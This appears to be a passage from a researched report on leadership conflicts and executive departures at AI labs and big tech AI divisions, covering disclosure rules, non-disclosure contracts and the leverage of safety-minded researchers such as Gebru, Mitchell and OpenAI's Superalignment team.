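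Giannandrea kept his title for months afterwards but had fewer responsibilities. On December 1 Apple announced that he was stepping down and would advise the company until he retired in spring 2026. Cook said Apple was "thankful for the role John played in building and advancing our AI work." He also credited Federighi with overseeing the new Siri, but did not mention that Giannandrea had previously been in charge of Siri.

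Apple split up Giannandrea's organization and more or less abolished the post of AI chief. Amar Subramanya, whom Apple hired from Microsoft, took over AI models, research and safety evaluation. He reports to Federighi, which puts him one level further from the chief executive than Giannandrea was. The rest of the organization went to two other executives.

Giannandrea's replacement looks like an ordinary response to poor performance. Siri was late, and he is not known to have fought to keep it or to have disagreed with Cook about the direction of Apple's AI. The report that Cook had lost confidence in him relied on unnamed sources, but Apple's next moves fit it well.

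### Amazon

Rohit Prasad was the head scientist of Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. In 2023 Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, put him in charge of a new group working toward artificial general intelligence. The group later built the company's Nova models.

Jassy announced Prasad's exit and replacement in a single message to staff on December 17, 2025. He wrote that Prasad had decided to leave at the end of the year, and thanked him. He also wrote that several of Amazon's new technologies had reached an "inflection point." He combined Prasad's group with the teams working on custom chips and quantum computing, and put Peter DeSantis, a 27-year veteran who had run much of Amazon's cloud infrastructure, in charge of the combined group. Pieter Abbeel, a robotics researcher, would lead work on the most advanced models.

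There is a reasonable engineering case for putting models and chips under one person. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, made it for his own company in a June 2026 interview on The Verge's podcast Decoder, *Microsoft’s AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won’t take your job*. He said that adapting one of Microsoft's models and the company's own chip to each other improved performance per watt by a factor of 1.4. That argument doesn't explain why DeSantis rather than Prasad should run the combined group.

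Prasad may have resigned first, so that Jassy had to replace him. Or Jassy may have decided to put DeSantis above Prasad, who preferred to leave. Amazon's models also had a lower profile than Anthropic's, so Jassy may have wanted better results. The public record doesn't show whether Prasad's departure was due to a conflict, poor performance or his own choice.

### Meta

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares data for training AI models. Scale's 28-year-old chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta. On June 30 Mark Zuckerberg told staff that he was combining Meta's AI teams into a new organization, Meta Superintelligence Labs, led by Wang as chief AI officer. He called Wang "the most impressive founder of his generation."

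Witman (2026) reports in *A 44-minute call and a memo* that Zuckerberg and Wang later traced the lab's origins to a single phone call. Meta's finance chief warned that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms." Because Zuckerberg had voting control of Meta, a colleague with doubts could do little more than warn.

Wang's arrival pushed aside the generative AI group, which had built Meta's Llama models, and FAIR, the research lab Yann LeCun had founded in 2013. LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor. He had been reporting to the chief product officer and now had to report to Wang.

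In July Zuckerberg named Shengjia Zhao, a researcher hired from OpenAI, chief scientist of the new organization. LeCun posted that his own role as FAIR's chief scientist had not changed. That was formally true, but Zhao was now chief scientist for the models Meta cared about most.

On August 19 Wang divided the organization into four teams. TBD Lab would build the largest models, FAIR would do long-term research, and the other two would handle products and infrastructure. In October Meta cut about 600 jobs across the organization, including some at FAIR but none at TBD Lab. The Information reported the same month that Meta had tightened its review of FAIR's papers before publication, and that LeCun had talked about giving up his post.

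LeCun announced on November 19 that he would leave at the end of the year. He planned to start a company to build AI that learns how the physical world works, with Meta as a partner. He thanked Zuckerberg and other executives and called the creation of FAIR his "proudest non-technical accomplishment."

LeCun was much less polite in an interview that the Financial Times published on January 2, 2026. He called Wang, his new boss, "young" and "inexperienced," and said of reporting to him, "You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do." He acknowledged that test results for Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025, "were fudged a little bit." He said Zuckerberg then lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI group. LeCun also thought large language models were a dead end on the way to superintelligence, while the people Meta had just hired were committed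 to them.

Of the four companies, Meta had the clearest leadership conflict. LeCun disagreed with the lab's direction, was given a boss he did not respect, and left. His account has some weaknesses as evidence, because he was raising money for a company whose selling point is that large language models won't be enough, and he had been arguing this for years before Wang arrived. Nobody is known to have forced him out, so his exit was both a conflict and a voluntary departure. What happened to the generative AI group, as LeCun tells it, sounds more like a penalty for poor work.

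Wang was still Meta's AI chief in late November 2026, according to Lichtenberg's *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (2026). A Wall Street Journal article, published in Hebrew by the Israeli newspaper Globes in October, credited him with taking Meta's AI product Muse to the top of the rankings and making the company competitive in AI again, but said he had caused resentment among employees. Muse's success makes LeCun's complaint about inexperience look weaker, but the resentment suggests LeCun may have had a point about how Wang treats people. Neither is evidence about whether large language models can reach superintelligence.

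### Microsoft

In March 2024, Microsoft hired Suleyman, whom Google had once moved to a policy job without a large team, as chief executive of a new organization, Microsoft AI. In *Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot*, Nadella (2024) wrote that it would focus on Copilot, the company's AI assistant, and "our other consumer AI products and research." Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Copilot, the search engine Bing and the browser Edge, was to report to Suleyman with his entire team. Within about a week Parakhin was looking for another role, and he later became chief technology officer of the online shopping company Shopify.

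Suleyman never ran all of Microsoft's AI. Nadella left overall strategy with Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and the version of Copilot for office software with Rajesh Jha. In January 2025 Nadella set up another group alongside Suleyman's, in which Jay Parikh would lead work on tools for developers, including GitHub Copilot (Microsoft's *Introducing CoreAI*).

Suleyman could not build the most powerful models either. Microsoft's contract with OpenAI barred the company from pursuing artificial general intelligence on its own and capped the size of the models it could train (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*). A new contract in October 2025 removed those limits. The next month Suleyman announced a Superintelligence team that he would lead, and for about four months he was in charge of both the models and consumer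 Copilot.

On March 17, 2026, Suleyman lost responsibility for Copilot. *Announcing Copilot leadership update* contains the memos that he and Nadella sent to staff about the change. Nadella merged the consumer and business versions and gave them to Jacob Andreou, who had worked in Suleyman's organization and would now report to Nadella. Suleyman would lead the work on models and keep reporting to Nadella. Nadella wrote that he and Suleyman had "been working towards this plan for some time."

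Suleyman told staff that the change would let him "focus all my energy on our Superintelligence efforts." Andreou would keep a "dotted line" to him, meaning a secondary reporting line, with the main authority held by another boss. Suleyman also wrote that he had come to Microsoft with an "overriding mission" to create superintelligence. That is hard to reconcile with the 2024 memo, under which he was hired to run consumer products when the OpenAI contract ruled out work on superintelligence. When Decoder asked whether the new role had been the plan when he was hired, he said it had been the plan "for the last 18 months," or since about December 2024, nine months after he joined.

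GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, described the reorganization as narrowing Suleyman's role. *Microsoft Reorgs Its AI Businesses*, a commentary on the website Thurrott, called it "a demotion of sorts" and suggested that Suleyman's "human-centric views" might have been at odds with Nadella's more aggressive approach. Calling it a demotion is fair, because a former subordinate now had a large part of Suleyman's old job. The suggested conflict with Nadella was a guess, and nothing in the memos or in Suleyman's later interview supports it.

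Copilot's poor results are a more likely reason. GeekWire reported that only about 3% of users of Microsoft's office software were paying for its version of Copilot, but Jha, not Suleyman, had been responsible for that product. Suleyman's consumer version had a low-single-digit share of chatbot use, far behind ChatGPT. Andreou had been at Microsoft for only a year when Nadella promoted him. In *The 33-year-old executive Satya Nadella is trusting to save Microsoft’s AI strategy*, Herrera (2026) took this as a sign of how urgently Nadella wanted Copilot to improve.

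Suleyman may also have wanted the change. He kept his title, still reported directly to Nadella, and told staff he had secured the long-term computing power he needed. Nadella called Suleyman's work "foundational to everything we build" and would hardly have given it to someone he had lost faith in. Microsoft may have made the change because the product was weak, because Suleyman preferred the new job, or for both reasons. There is too little evidence to call it a conflict.

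Mustafa Suleyman was still chief executive of Microsoft AI in November 2026, when he called AI that improves AI a dangerous capability, according to *Really, really nervous* (Abhijith M B, 2026). It is less clear how directly he runs the Superintelligence team. Soon after the March reorganization, Microsoft hired Ali Farhadi, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, to work under him, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft’s latest AI hire frees Mustafa Suleyman to chase superintelligence*. In June Suleyman still spoke of "my entire Superintelligence team," but by August GeekWire's *Microsoft 2.5* (2026) was calling Farhadi the head of the team. Both descriptions can be right if Farhadi manages it on Suleyman's behalf. There is no sign that Farhadi reports directly to Nadella, as Hassabis's deputy did to Sundar Pichai.

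### How well the sequence fits

| AI leader | New executive | Work that moved | What happened to the leader | Tone in public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giannandrea, Apple | Rockwell, beside him | Siri and robotics first, the rest nine months later | Adviser, then retirement | Thanks, no dispute |
| Prasad, Amazon | DeSantis, in his place | Everything at once | Left within weeks | Thanks, no dispute |
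| LeCun, Meta | Wang, above him | Little, though FAIR lost staff and standing | Left to found a company | Thanks, then open criticism |
| Suleyman, Microsoft | Andreou, beside him | Copilot | Still in post, with a narrower job | Praise, no dispute |

Only Giannandrea went through every stage in order. At Amazon, the stages came all at once, so if Prasad lost any influence beforehand, it did not happen publicly. LeCun had no large product team for Zuckerberg to take away, and he got no advisory title. Suleyman has stopped halfway through the stages, and there is no particular reason to think he must go through the rest.

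The sequence is also not a reliable sign of conflict, because ordinary retirements follow much the same pattern. Jha announced his retirement in March 2026, after more than 35 years at Microsoft. He would stay on as an adviser, and he wrote that he and Nadella had "been working on succession for some time" (Jha and Nadella, in *Microsoft announces Experiences + Devices leadership changes*). Nadella used almost the same words about Suleyman later that month. In October Ryan Roslansky, who ran LinkedIn and the office software, said he was leaving too. He would advise Nadella until the end of the year while some executives moved to new bosses, including Andreou (Millward, 2026, in *Microsoft's Ryan Roslansky To Exit, Copilot Maker Shifts Leadership*).

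Neither man is known to have fallen out with Nadella. Microsoft's executives seem to get an advisory title and a warm memo whether or not anything went wrong, so these are weak evidence of whether there was a conflict. Losing responsibilities months before leaving, as Giannandrea did, is stronger evidence, although a company might also reassign work to prepare for a planned succession.

Lin Junyang's departure from China's Alibaba in March 2026 partly fits the pattern. Lin, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen family of AI models, announced on X that he was "stepping down" but gave no reason. Chinese media linked his exit to a plan to split up his team's work and to the arrival of a researcher from Google DeepMind, which would match the first two steps. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, then told staff that he had accepted the resignation and thanked Lin. But Lin had announced his exit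 before the company could, and a colleague had already posted that leaving wasn't Lin's choice. If the colleague was right, this was probably a conflict, but Lin's post doesn't make that clear.

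## How much do outsiders learn, and how soon?

AI companies usually announce a senior departure on the day it happens. They take much longer to explain it, and the documents that could confirm the explanation often stay private. Measuring these delays allows a fairer comparison of corporate and independent labs than relying on impressions of which kind discloses less.

### The delays in five cases

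| Case | Event | First public report | First credible account of the reasons | First documents or sworn evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk leaves OpenAI | February 2018 | Same month | By March 2024 | March 2024, about six years later |
| OpenAI dismisses Altman | November 17, 2023 | Same day | March 2024, almost four months later | October 2025, more than 22 months later |
| Suleyman goes on leave from DeepMind | July 2019 | August 21, 2019 | January 2021, about 18 months later | None |
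| Google ends the talks on DeepMind's independence | April 2021 | May 2021 | May 2021 | None |
| Hassabis gives up running DeepMind | August 5, 2026 | Same day | Later in 2026, from unnamed sources who disagree | None |

Documents or testimony have come out only in the two OpenAI cases, both times because Elon Musk sued. The company might otherwise have kept all of that evidence private. Although OpenAI was an independent lab, it was not open about Musk's departure, which it had attributed to a possible conflict of interest with Tesla.

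The delays also depend on the date they are measured from. DeepMind's founders began seeking independence in 2015, and the public first heard about the campaign almost six years later, a month after it had failed. Sutskever had considered removing Sam Altman for at least a year before the vote. Outsiders had four days to affect the result of Altman's dismissal, the only one of the five disputes they learned about in time to do so.

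Conflicts at corporate labs do not always take longer to become public. About six weeks after Yann LeCun announced that he was leaving Meta, the Financial Times published his complaints about his new boss.

### What US law makes companies report

A company with shares on a US stock exchange must report certain events to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator, on a public document called Form 8-K, generally within four business days. The SEC first proposed two business days, but companies objected that this was too short.

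Item 5.02 of the form covers the departure of every director but of only a few officers: the chief executive, the president, the heads of finance, accounting and operations, and anyone who does a similar job. In 2006, as Posner noted in *Reminder*, the SEC added the "named executive officers," who are broadly the chief executive, the finance chief and the three other highest-paid executive officers.

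When one of these officers leaves, the company has to report only the fact and the date. The SEC had proposed requiring the reason too, but dropped the idea after objections, which it summarized in the Federal Register (2004). Some commenters said disclosing an illness would embarrass the officer. Others warned that an officer who disputed the stated reason might sue for defamation. A third group argued publishing a disagreement between two officers about policy or strategy would interfere with how companies normally make decisions. The SEC found all these concerns valid. The third objection covers most of the disputes described here, so US law leaves companies free to keep them private.

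Companies must disclose more when a director leaves over a disagreement than when an officer does. If a director resigns or refuses to stand again because of a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices, and an executive officer knows about it, the company must briefly describe the disagreement. It must also file any letter the director has written about the circumstances, and give the director a chance to dispute its account publicly. Before 2004, a company had to disclose the disagreement only if the director asked. The rules probably differ because shareholders elect directors and need to know if one has quit in protest, while officers work for the board.

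The SEC interprets "disagreement" broadly enough to include arguments about a board's own process. Guidance reproduced by PwC cites a 2007 case in which the SEC decided that a dispute at Hewlett-Packard counted. The dispute was over how the chairman and other directors had dealt with a colleague accused of leaking.

If OpenAI had been a listed company in 2018, this rule would have applied to Musk's departure because he was a director. The company must describe a disagreement that management believes caused a director's resignation "in whole or in part." Tesla may have been one reason Musk left, but OpenAI's announcement could not have cited it and left out the fight over control.

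The rule would have helped outsiders less in November 2023. OpenAI dismissed Altman on a Friday, and because of Thanksgiving, a filing would not have been due until the following Friday, more than two days after he returned.

### Why the rule misses most AI chiefs

The heads of AI divisions mostly fall outside Item 5.02. Under SEC staff guidance (2017), its rules on directors and principal officers apply to those of the listed company, not its subsidiaries. Replacing DeepMind's chief executive therefore doesn't count as a change of principal officer at Alphabet. A division head could be covered as a named executive officer of the parent, but only if the parent classes them as an executive officer and they are among its best paid. None of the AI chiefs who lost posts or responsibilities at Alphabet, Apple, Amazon, Meta or Microsoft appears to have been a named executive officer.

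Google published the messages from Pichai and Hassabis on its blog on August 5. Neither the messages nor Nolan's report that day mentions a Form 8-K. Alphabet probably didn't have to file one, though it could have voluntarily. If the filing requirement had covered Hassabis, the deadline would have been August 11, and investors would have learned nothing from the form that wasn't already on the blog.

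Alphabet's shares fell on August 5, so investors cared about something in Google's news. But whether a company must report a departure depends on the person's title and pay, not on their importance to the company's future.

The same guidance has a rule that would fit the quieter cases well if it applied to them. A company that gives a principal operating officer's duties to other people must report a termination, even if the officer stays on with the same title. Apple did much the same to John Giannandrea in March 2025 when it gave Siri to someone else, nine months before it announced that he was stepping down. If he had been a covered officer, Apple might have had to report the change that spring. Microsoft would have had a better argument for not reporting the change in Suleyman's role in 2026, because he was still running an important part of his old organization.

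Even for covered officers, companies do not have to report that someone is thinking about resigning. The duty begins when the person gives notice of a decision to resign. Item 5.02 would not have required Alphabet to disclose Hassabis's talks with Pichai about a new role while they were going on.

The SEC designed these rules to help markets price shares quickly and to give insiders less time to profit from private information, and they do this reasonably well. The SEC did not intend them to show the public whether a chief scientist left because of a dangerous model.

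### When an independent lab lists its shares

Anthropic became subject to these rules when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. If Dario Amodei, its chief executive, or Daniela Amodei, its president, lost their post, the company would have to report it within four business days. If a director resigned over a disagreement about safety, Anthropic would have to describe the disagreement. OpenAI has no such duties while its shares remain unlisted.

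Anthropic's registration statement had already explained how the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the founders share control of the board. Without it, outsiders would have struggled to work out whose votes could remove Dario Amodei. Few companies describe control of their boards so fully unless they want to sell shares.

A dispute at Anthropic could still stay private in several ways. The trustees who choose most of the directors are not directors, so Item 5.02 doesn't cover a trustee who quits in protest. A head of safety research could leave without a filing unless they were a named executive officer. According to the SEC's guidance, a company that decides not to nominate a director for another term doesn't have to file a Form 8-K if the director serves out the current one. A director dropped over a disagreement would have to resign, or refuse to stand for re-election, to put the disagreement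 on the record.

A stock market listing therefore helps outsiders learn most about disputes that reach the board. These are also the hardest disputes for an independent lab to hide, because outsiders notice when a chief executive leaves. Conflicts among researchers and managers below the board stay about as private as they were before the listing.

### DeepMind's filings in Britain

DeepMind's British company, DeepMind Technologies Limited, files documents with Companies House, the UK's public company register. A private company normally has nine months after its financial year ends to file accounts. It must report a director's arrival or departure within 14 days, but a departure notice gives only the date, not the reason.

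Outsiders have learned more from DeepMind's accounts than from the notices. Before Parmy Olson reported in May 2021 that the independence talks had failed, the accounts showed that DeepMind's losses were growing and that all of its revenue came from other Alphabet companies. A careful reader could have worked out that the lab would struggle to survive alone, but not that its founders had spent years trying to make it independent.

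The British company is also not the same as Google DeepMind, the division that Hassabis ran, which includes many people who work for Google in California. Someone can lose the job of running the division while staying on the British company's board, in which case the company has no departure to report.

### Leaks, books and lawsuits

Most of what outsiders know about these conflicts comes from leaks or from people who waited years to speak. Leaks come sooner but are often incomplete. After news of Suleyman's leave leaked in August 2019, many people assumed he would return to DeepMind, according to The Standard, and his move to Google that December bewildered people who followed the lab.

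Leaks also favor whoever is willing to talk. A reporter can compare conflicting accounts of, for example, why Hassabis gave up his job, but usually can't tell readers who the sources are or what they have to gain.

Books give more detail but take longer to appear. Google and DeepMind's founders agreed on a term sheet in 2018, and Sebastian Mallaby's book described it in 2026. Google had ended the talks long before then, so the information mainly interested historians and people negotiating similar deals.

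Lawsuits produce the best evidence because discovery is compulsory, witnesses who lie under oath risk prosecution, and a hostile lawyer can test what they say. Sutskever's memo about Altman looked damning until OpenAI's lawyer established how much of it was secondhand. An interview would probably not have revealed that.

Judges often let companies keep sensitive material from discovery confidential, so outsiders mainly see what the lawyers file openly or use at trial. The lawyers also ask about what matters to their case, which may not be what outsiders most want to know. Outsiders still learned from the testimony in Musk's trial, which was already public when he lost.

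A lawsuit that settles usually reveals much less than one that goes to trial. Alphabet's shareholders sued over its handling of sexual harassment complaints, and in 2020 the company agreed to spend $310 million on diversity and inclusion to end the case, according to Fortune. A large company can afford to settle before its executives have to testify. It can also find an unhappy executive another job, as Google did for Suleyman, and someone who still works there is unlikely to sue. So a trial like Musk's seems less likely at a corporate parent, though still possible. The former xAI engineer who sued in June 2026 may yet obtain documents from a division of SpaceX.

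### Contracts that keep people quiet

Outsiders may struggle to learn about a conflict from former employees because many have signed agreements not to talk. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI's exit papers included a non-disparagement clause, which barred former employees from criticizing the company for the rest of their lives. They also couldn't reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign risked losing vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned, which for some was worth millions of dollars.

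Altman said that he had not known about the threat to vested equity and was embarrassed by it, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity. The company removed the clause from its exit papers and told former employees that it would not enforce it. But a threat like this can keep people quiet even if it is never carried out. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign and spoke publicly about it. We can't tell how many others stayed silent because of the clause rather than because they had nothing to say.

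The episode counts against the idea that independent labs are naturally more open. It also shows a kind of pressure that works especially well when a company's shares are unlisted. An employee who leaves Google can sell vested Alphabet shares the same day. OpenAI's former employees could usually sell only when the company arranged a sale, so they had to stay on good terms with it for longer. A corporate parent has more influence over current employees, through unvested stock and jobs elsewhere in the company.

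DeepMind itself kept complaints private, including through confidential settlements over Suleyman's conduct. In a separate case, an employee complained in December 2019 that a senior researcher had sexually assaulted her. She told the Financial Times that she was not allowed to tell anyone about it, including her manager, who kept pressing her to attend meetings in the building where the man worked. Her case became public in March 2022. Matt Whaley, a union official who had advised her and other DeepMind staff, told Fortune that hers was not the worst case he had handled there, but that non-disclosure agreements barred him from saying more. DeepMind said it had investigated thoroughly, dismissed the man without severance pay, and told him in September 2019 not to contact her.

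This complaint was about a crime, not a leadership conflict, but the same rules of silence would apply to someone who complained about the head of a lab.

### The case for privacy

There are good reasons to keep some of this private. People who complain about a powerful manager may fear for their careers, and fewer would come forward if they expected press coverage. Someone accused of bullying may be innocent, and a public accusation is hard to undo. Privacy also lets a company correct a mistake without a crisis, as DeepMind did when it dealt with the complaints about Suleyman. Eileen Burbidge, an investor who had served on the panel that reviewed DeepMind's health work, told CNBC she was glad that the companies and Suleyman had taken the complaints seriously and that he had apologized. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, acted in public and lost control of events within days.

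This argument is strongest for complaints about personal conduct, but even there it depends on whether the complainant chooses to stay silent. The woman who complained at DeepMind published her open letter anonymously, partly to protect her privacy, but in it she asked the company to stop using non-disclosure agreements with victims of harassment. Letting complainants decide what to disclose would protect them better than binding them to silence.

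The argument is weaker for disputes about who controls an AI lab or how much risk it should take. Nobody had complained of mistreatment in the talks over DeepMind's independence, so there was no victim to protect. Google and the founders could fairly say that negotiations are easier in private, and publicity might have made both sides more stubborn. That would justify silence during the talks, but it doesn't explain why the contract that was supposed to govern DeepMind's most powerful technology is still secret more than twelve years after they signed it.

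Companies can also disclose reasons without naming victims or witnesses, as OpenAI did when it published a summary of the WilmerHale review.

### The conflicts nobody has heard about

The table of delays can include only conflicts that eventually became public, so it leaves out the longest delays, those of disputes that stay secret forever. If a corporate parent had ten conflicts and eight never came out, its average delay would be based only on the two that did.

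Corporate labs probably look more open than they are, because outsiders can't count the conflicts that never leaked. Suleyman's leave and DeepMind's talks with Google about independence both became public through leaks, and either might have stayed secret if a few people had kept quiet. The dismissal of an independent lab's chief executive could hardly have stayed secret for a week. But independent labs have also concealed conflicts, as OpenAI did when Musk and Dario Amodei left.

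One way to reduce the problem is to start from public leadership changes and count how many have a known explanation. The recent changes at Apple, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft make a suitable small sample, because the companies announced them whether or not there had been a dispute. LeCun gave a detailed account of his reasons, and Bloomberg's unnamed sources offered a plausible reason for Giannandrea's loss of Siri. Rohit Prasad's exit from Amazon and Suleyman's loss of Copilot are still unexplained, so the reasons are missing for about half of even these public changes.

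This method still misses changes that a company never announces, such as a research chief losing the right to approve a model's release. It also can't distinguish a job change caused by a well-hidden dispute from an ordinary one.

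## What leverage do safety-minded leaders have in each setting?

A safety-minded leader is a senior person who has given weight to preventing serious harm from AI even when that conflicts with speed or revenue. To win an argument against a chief executive, they need leverage, meaning that the other side would lose something by refusing. The safety-minded leaders the public has heard most about are often the ones who lost. If a senior researcher quietly persuades a chief executive to delay a risky model, outsiders may never hear about the dispute.

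In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people in a declining organization can leave, which he called exit, or stay and object, which he called voice. Objections carry more weight when the person making them could credibly leave. But exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality are often the first to go.

Hirschman also pointed out that leaving doesn't protect people from every harm. A researcher who quits over a dangerous model is still exposed to its risks if the lab releases it. Safety-minded people therefore have a reason to stay in jobs they dislike, and if their bosses know this, a threat to resign is less convincing.

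### Votes, computing power and releases

A board vote is the most powerful way to object from inside a company, because enough votes decide the dispute. Ilya Sutskever had one of six votes at OpenAI in 2023 and used it against Sam Altman. The head of an AI division has no vote on a dispute with the parent company's chief executive. Most safety leaders at independent labs are not directors either, so only a few people have this advantage, many of them founders.

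Leaders who allocate computing power can speed up one project and slow another without a vote. Inside a corporate parent, the AI division competes for chips with the cloud business and other units, and the chief executive can decide who gets them. The parent can usually afford more chips, so a safety team with the chief executive's support may do well. An independent lab divides its own supply but rents much of it from other companies. It needs revenue to pay for this, which makes research that brings in no money an obvious place to cut spending.

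Some leaders can also delay or stop a release. In a large company, product teams plan around a new model, so a leader who delays it has to argue with several other executives as well as the chief executive. At OpenAI, the safety committee that Zico Kolter chairs has the authority to stop a release.

That authority is useful only if the reviewers see the model. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman once told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. When a lawyer asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no," according to Dupré (2026) in *Under Threat of Perjury*. Altman has denied misleading her. If her account is right, OpenAI's safety board, though part of an independent lab, depended on the honesty of the executive it was supposed to check.

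### What it costs to leave

Companies pay senior AI researchers partly in shares that vest, or become theirs to keep, over several years. Someone with $8 million in shares vesting evenly over four years would give up $6 million by leaving after one. If the employer is Alphabet or Meta, those shares have a market price that a rival can match. Shares in an unlisted lab are harder to value and may rise much faster, so a rival would find them harder to match. Until 2024, employees leaving OpenAI also risked losing shares they had already earned, under the company's exit terms. Independent labs can therefore make it at least as hard for unhappy employees to leave as large companies do.

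Whether a company can enforce a non-compete clause, which bars people from joining a rival for a time, depends more on location than on ownership. California enforces almost none of them, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Apple all have their headquarters there. British courts enforce reasonable ones. Business Insider reported in 2025 that DeepMind had used non-competes of up to a year for some staff in Britain and paid them throughout. A rich parent company can easily afford to pay a researcher not to work for a year, and the field moves so fast that much of what the researcher knew may be out of date by the end of it.

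The strength of a threat to resign also depends on where the person would go. Satya Nadella wanted to keep Altman in 2023 partly because Altman might have gone to Google or xAI. A company loses less when a safety researcher leaves for a university, or quits because they believe nobody should build the next model. People who object to the AI race itself may therefore have less leverage than people who are willing to join a competitor.

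A leader has much more power if colleagues would leave too, particularly at an independent lab, which may have little of value besides its researchers and their work. A corporate parent, by contrast, has other businesses and often other AI teams. DeepMind's founders had loyal researchers and a billion-dollar pledge but still failed to win independence from Google.

Well-known researchers can also damage a company's reputation by criticizing it. A lab that has recruited staff by promising to be careful has a lot to lose if its safety chief says it isn't careful. Google can keep selling advertising regardless of what AI researchers think of it, but it still needs to hire them.

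### Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell at Google

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team, which studied the harm AI systems might do. In 2020 Gebru and several co-authors wrote a paper about the risks of large language models, including environmental damage and bias. Google was already using one of these models in its search engine, according to Fortune (2020). Google told Gebru to retract the paper, and in early December she lost her job.

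Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* contains both sides' accounts. In an email to a group of colleagues, Gebru wrote that she had told Google's public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it, and had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment. By her account, her manager's manager then called a meeting at a few hours' notice and ordered her to retract it within about a week. Her manager could only read her the criticisms from a confidential document, and she was not allowed to know who had written them.

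Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research at the time, told staff that reviewers had received the paper one day before its deadline, though they needed two weeks. He said the paper ignored newer work on making models more efficient and less biased. According to Dean, Gebru had said she would leave unless Google met several conditions, including naming everyone it had consulted about the paper. He wrote that the company accepted "her decision to resign."

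The two accounts of the review can both be true, since Gebru may have warned people early and still submitted the paper late. Dean's account of her departure is less convincing. Even in his version, Gebru had offered to "work on an end date" if Google refused her conditions, but Google ended her employment immediately and reportedly objected to the email she had sent her colleagues. She had threatened to leave to give her objections more weight, and Google preferred to let her go.

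More than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter supporting Timnit Gebru within days of her departure, along with 2,658 people from universities, industry and civil society, according to Computing's *Google employees express anger over 'sacking' of Timnit Gebru*. Almost 2,700 employees eventually signed, about 2% of Alphabet's workforce of roughly 135,000. Some outside researchers refused to review Google's AI papers. At OpenAI in 2023, more than 90% of the staff signed a letter threatening to quit. The Google letter called on the company to explain itself and commit to academic freedom, which is a much weaker form of pressure.

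On December 16 the Ethical AI team sent its own letter to executives including Sundar Pichai. The team wanted Google to offer Gebru a more senior job and wanted Dean and Megan Kacholia, another research executive, to apologize to her. Its members wrote that their research had to be free to challenge the company's "short-term interests and immediate revenue agendas" (Fortune, 2020).

Google responded on February 18, 2021, by putting its responsible AI teams under Marian Croak, an engineering executive who would report to Dean, according to Grant and Bass (2021). Dean, whose decision had started the protest, thus remained in charge of the people protesting.

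Google fired Mitchell the next day. According to a source in Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021), she had been searching company correspondence for evidence to support Gebru's claims of discrimination. Google said that she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by taking confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. These accounts are also compatible, because an employee can break the rules while looking for evidence of wrongdoing. By then Mitchell had been locked out of her email and calendar for five weeks, BNN Bloomberg (2021) reported, which shows that an employer can cut off access to evidence when its own staff are investigating it.

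Google finished its inquiry into Gebru's exit on the day it fired Mitchell, and declined to say what it had found. Dean apologized to staff for how he had handled the matter. The company promised to link executives' pay to diversity goals, change how it dealt with employee exits and double the human resources staff working on retention. Research executives also said that before July they would change how scientists' papers were reviewed, according to a recording described in Reuters' *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt* (2021).

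The protest won changes in procedure, but Gebru and Mitchell did not get their jobs back, and their team gained no power to publish over an executive's objection. Google also failed to suppress the paper, which came out at an academic conference in March 2021 and became one of the best-known criticisms of language models. Samy Bengio, Gebru's former manager, resigned the following month.

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell's conflict with Google was as public as most of those at independent labs, because both were already well known and spoke openly. But publicity gave them little leverage over a company with so many sources of income.

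### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up the Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment (research on making AI do what people intend), co-led the team and aimed to solve the main technical problems in four years. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date."

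OpenAI's promise to dedicate 20% of its computing power to controlling superintelligence was vaguer than it sounded. The promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so if its supply later grew tenfold, the commitment would amount to 2% of the total. OpenAI planned to spread the 20% over four years but set no schedule. It also expected "many teams to contribute" to the problem, so Superalignment had no clear right to the full amount.

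In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), half a dozen people familiar with the team said it never received anything close to 20%, and that executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. Nobody had told the team whether to expect 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the total in the fourth year, so OpenAI could refuse every request and still say it had time to deliver.

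Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Murati was among those involved in the decisions. She was also the main source of the complaints about Altman in Sutskever's memo. Altman was therefore not solely responsible for the shortage of chips, and an executive who distrusted him could still think that other projects needed the chips more.

Five of Kahn's sources said the team's chip shortage got worse after the board failed to remove Altman in November 2023. Sutskever, who had been the only person on the team with enough "political capital" to argue successfully for its share, never returned to work. Another source said the team had struggled for chips from the start. Either way, the team's access to chips depended heavily on Sutskever's standing, which he lost by voting to remove Altman.

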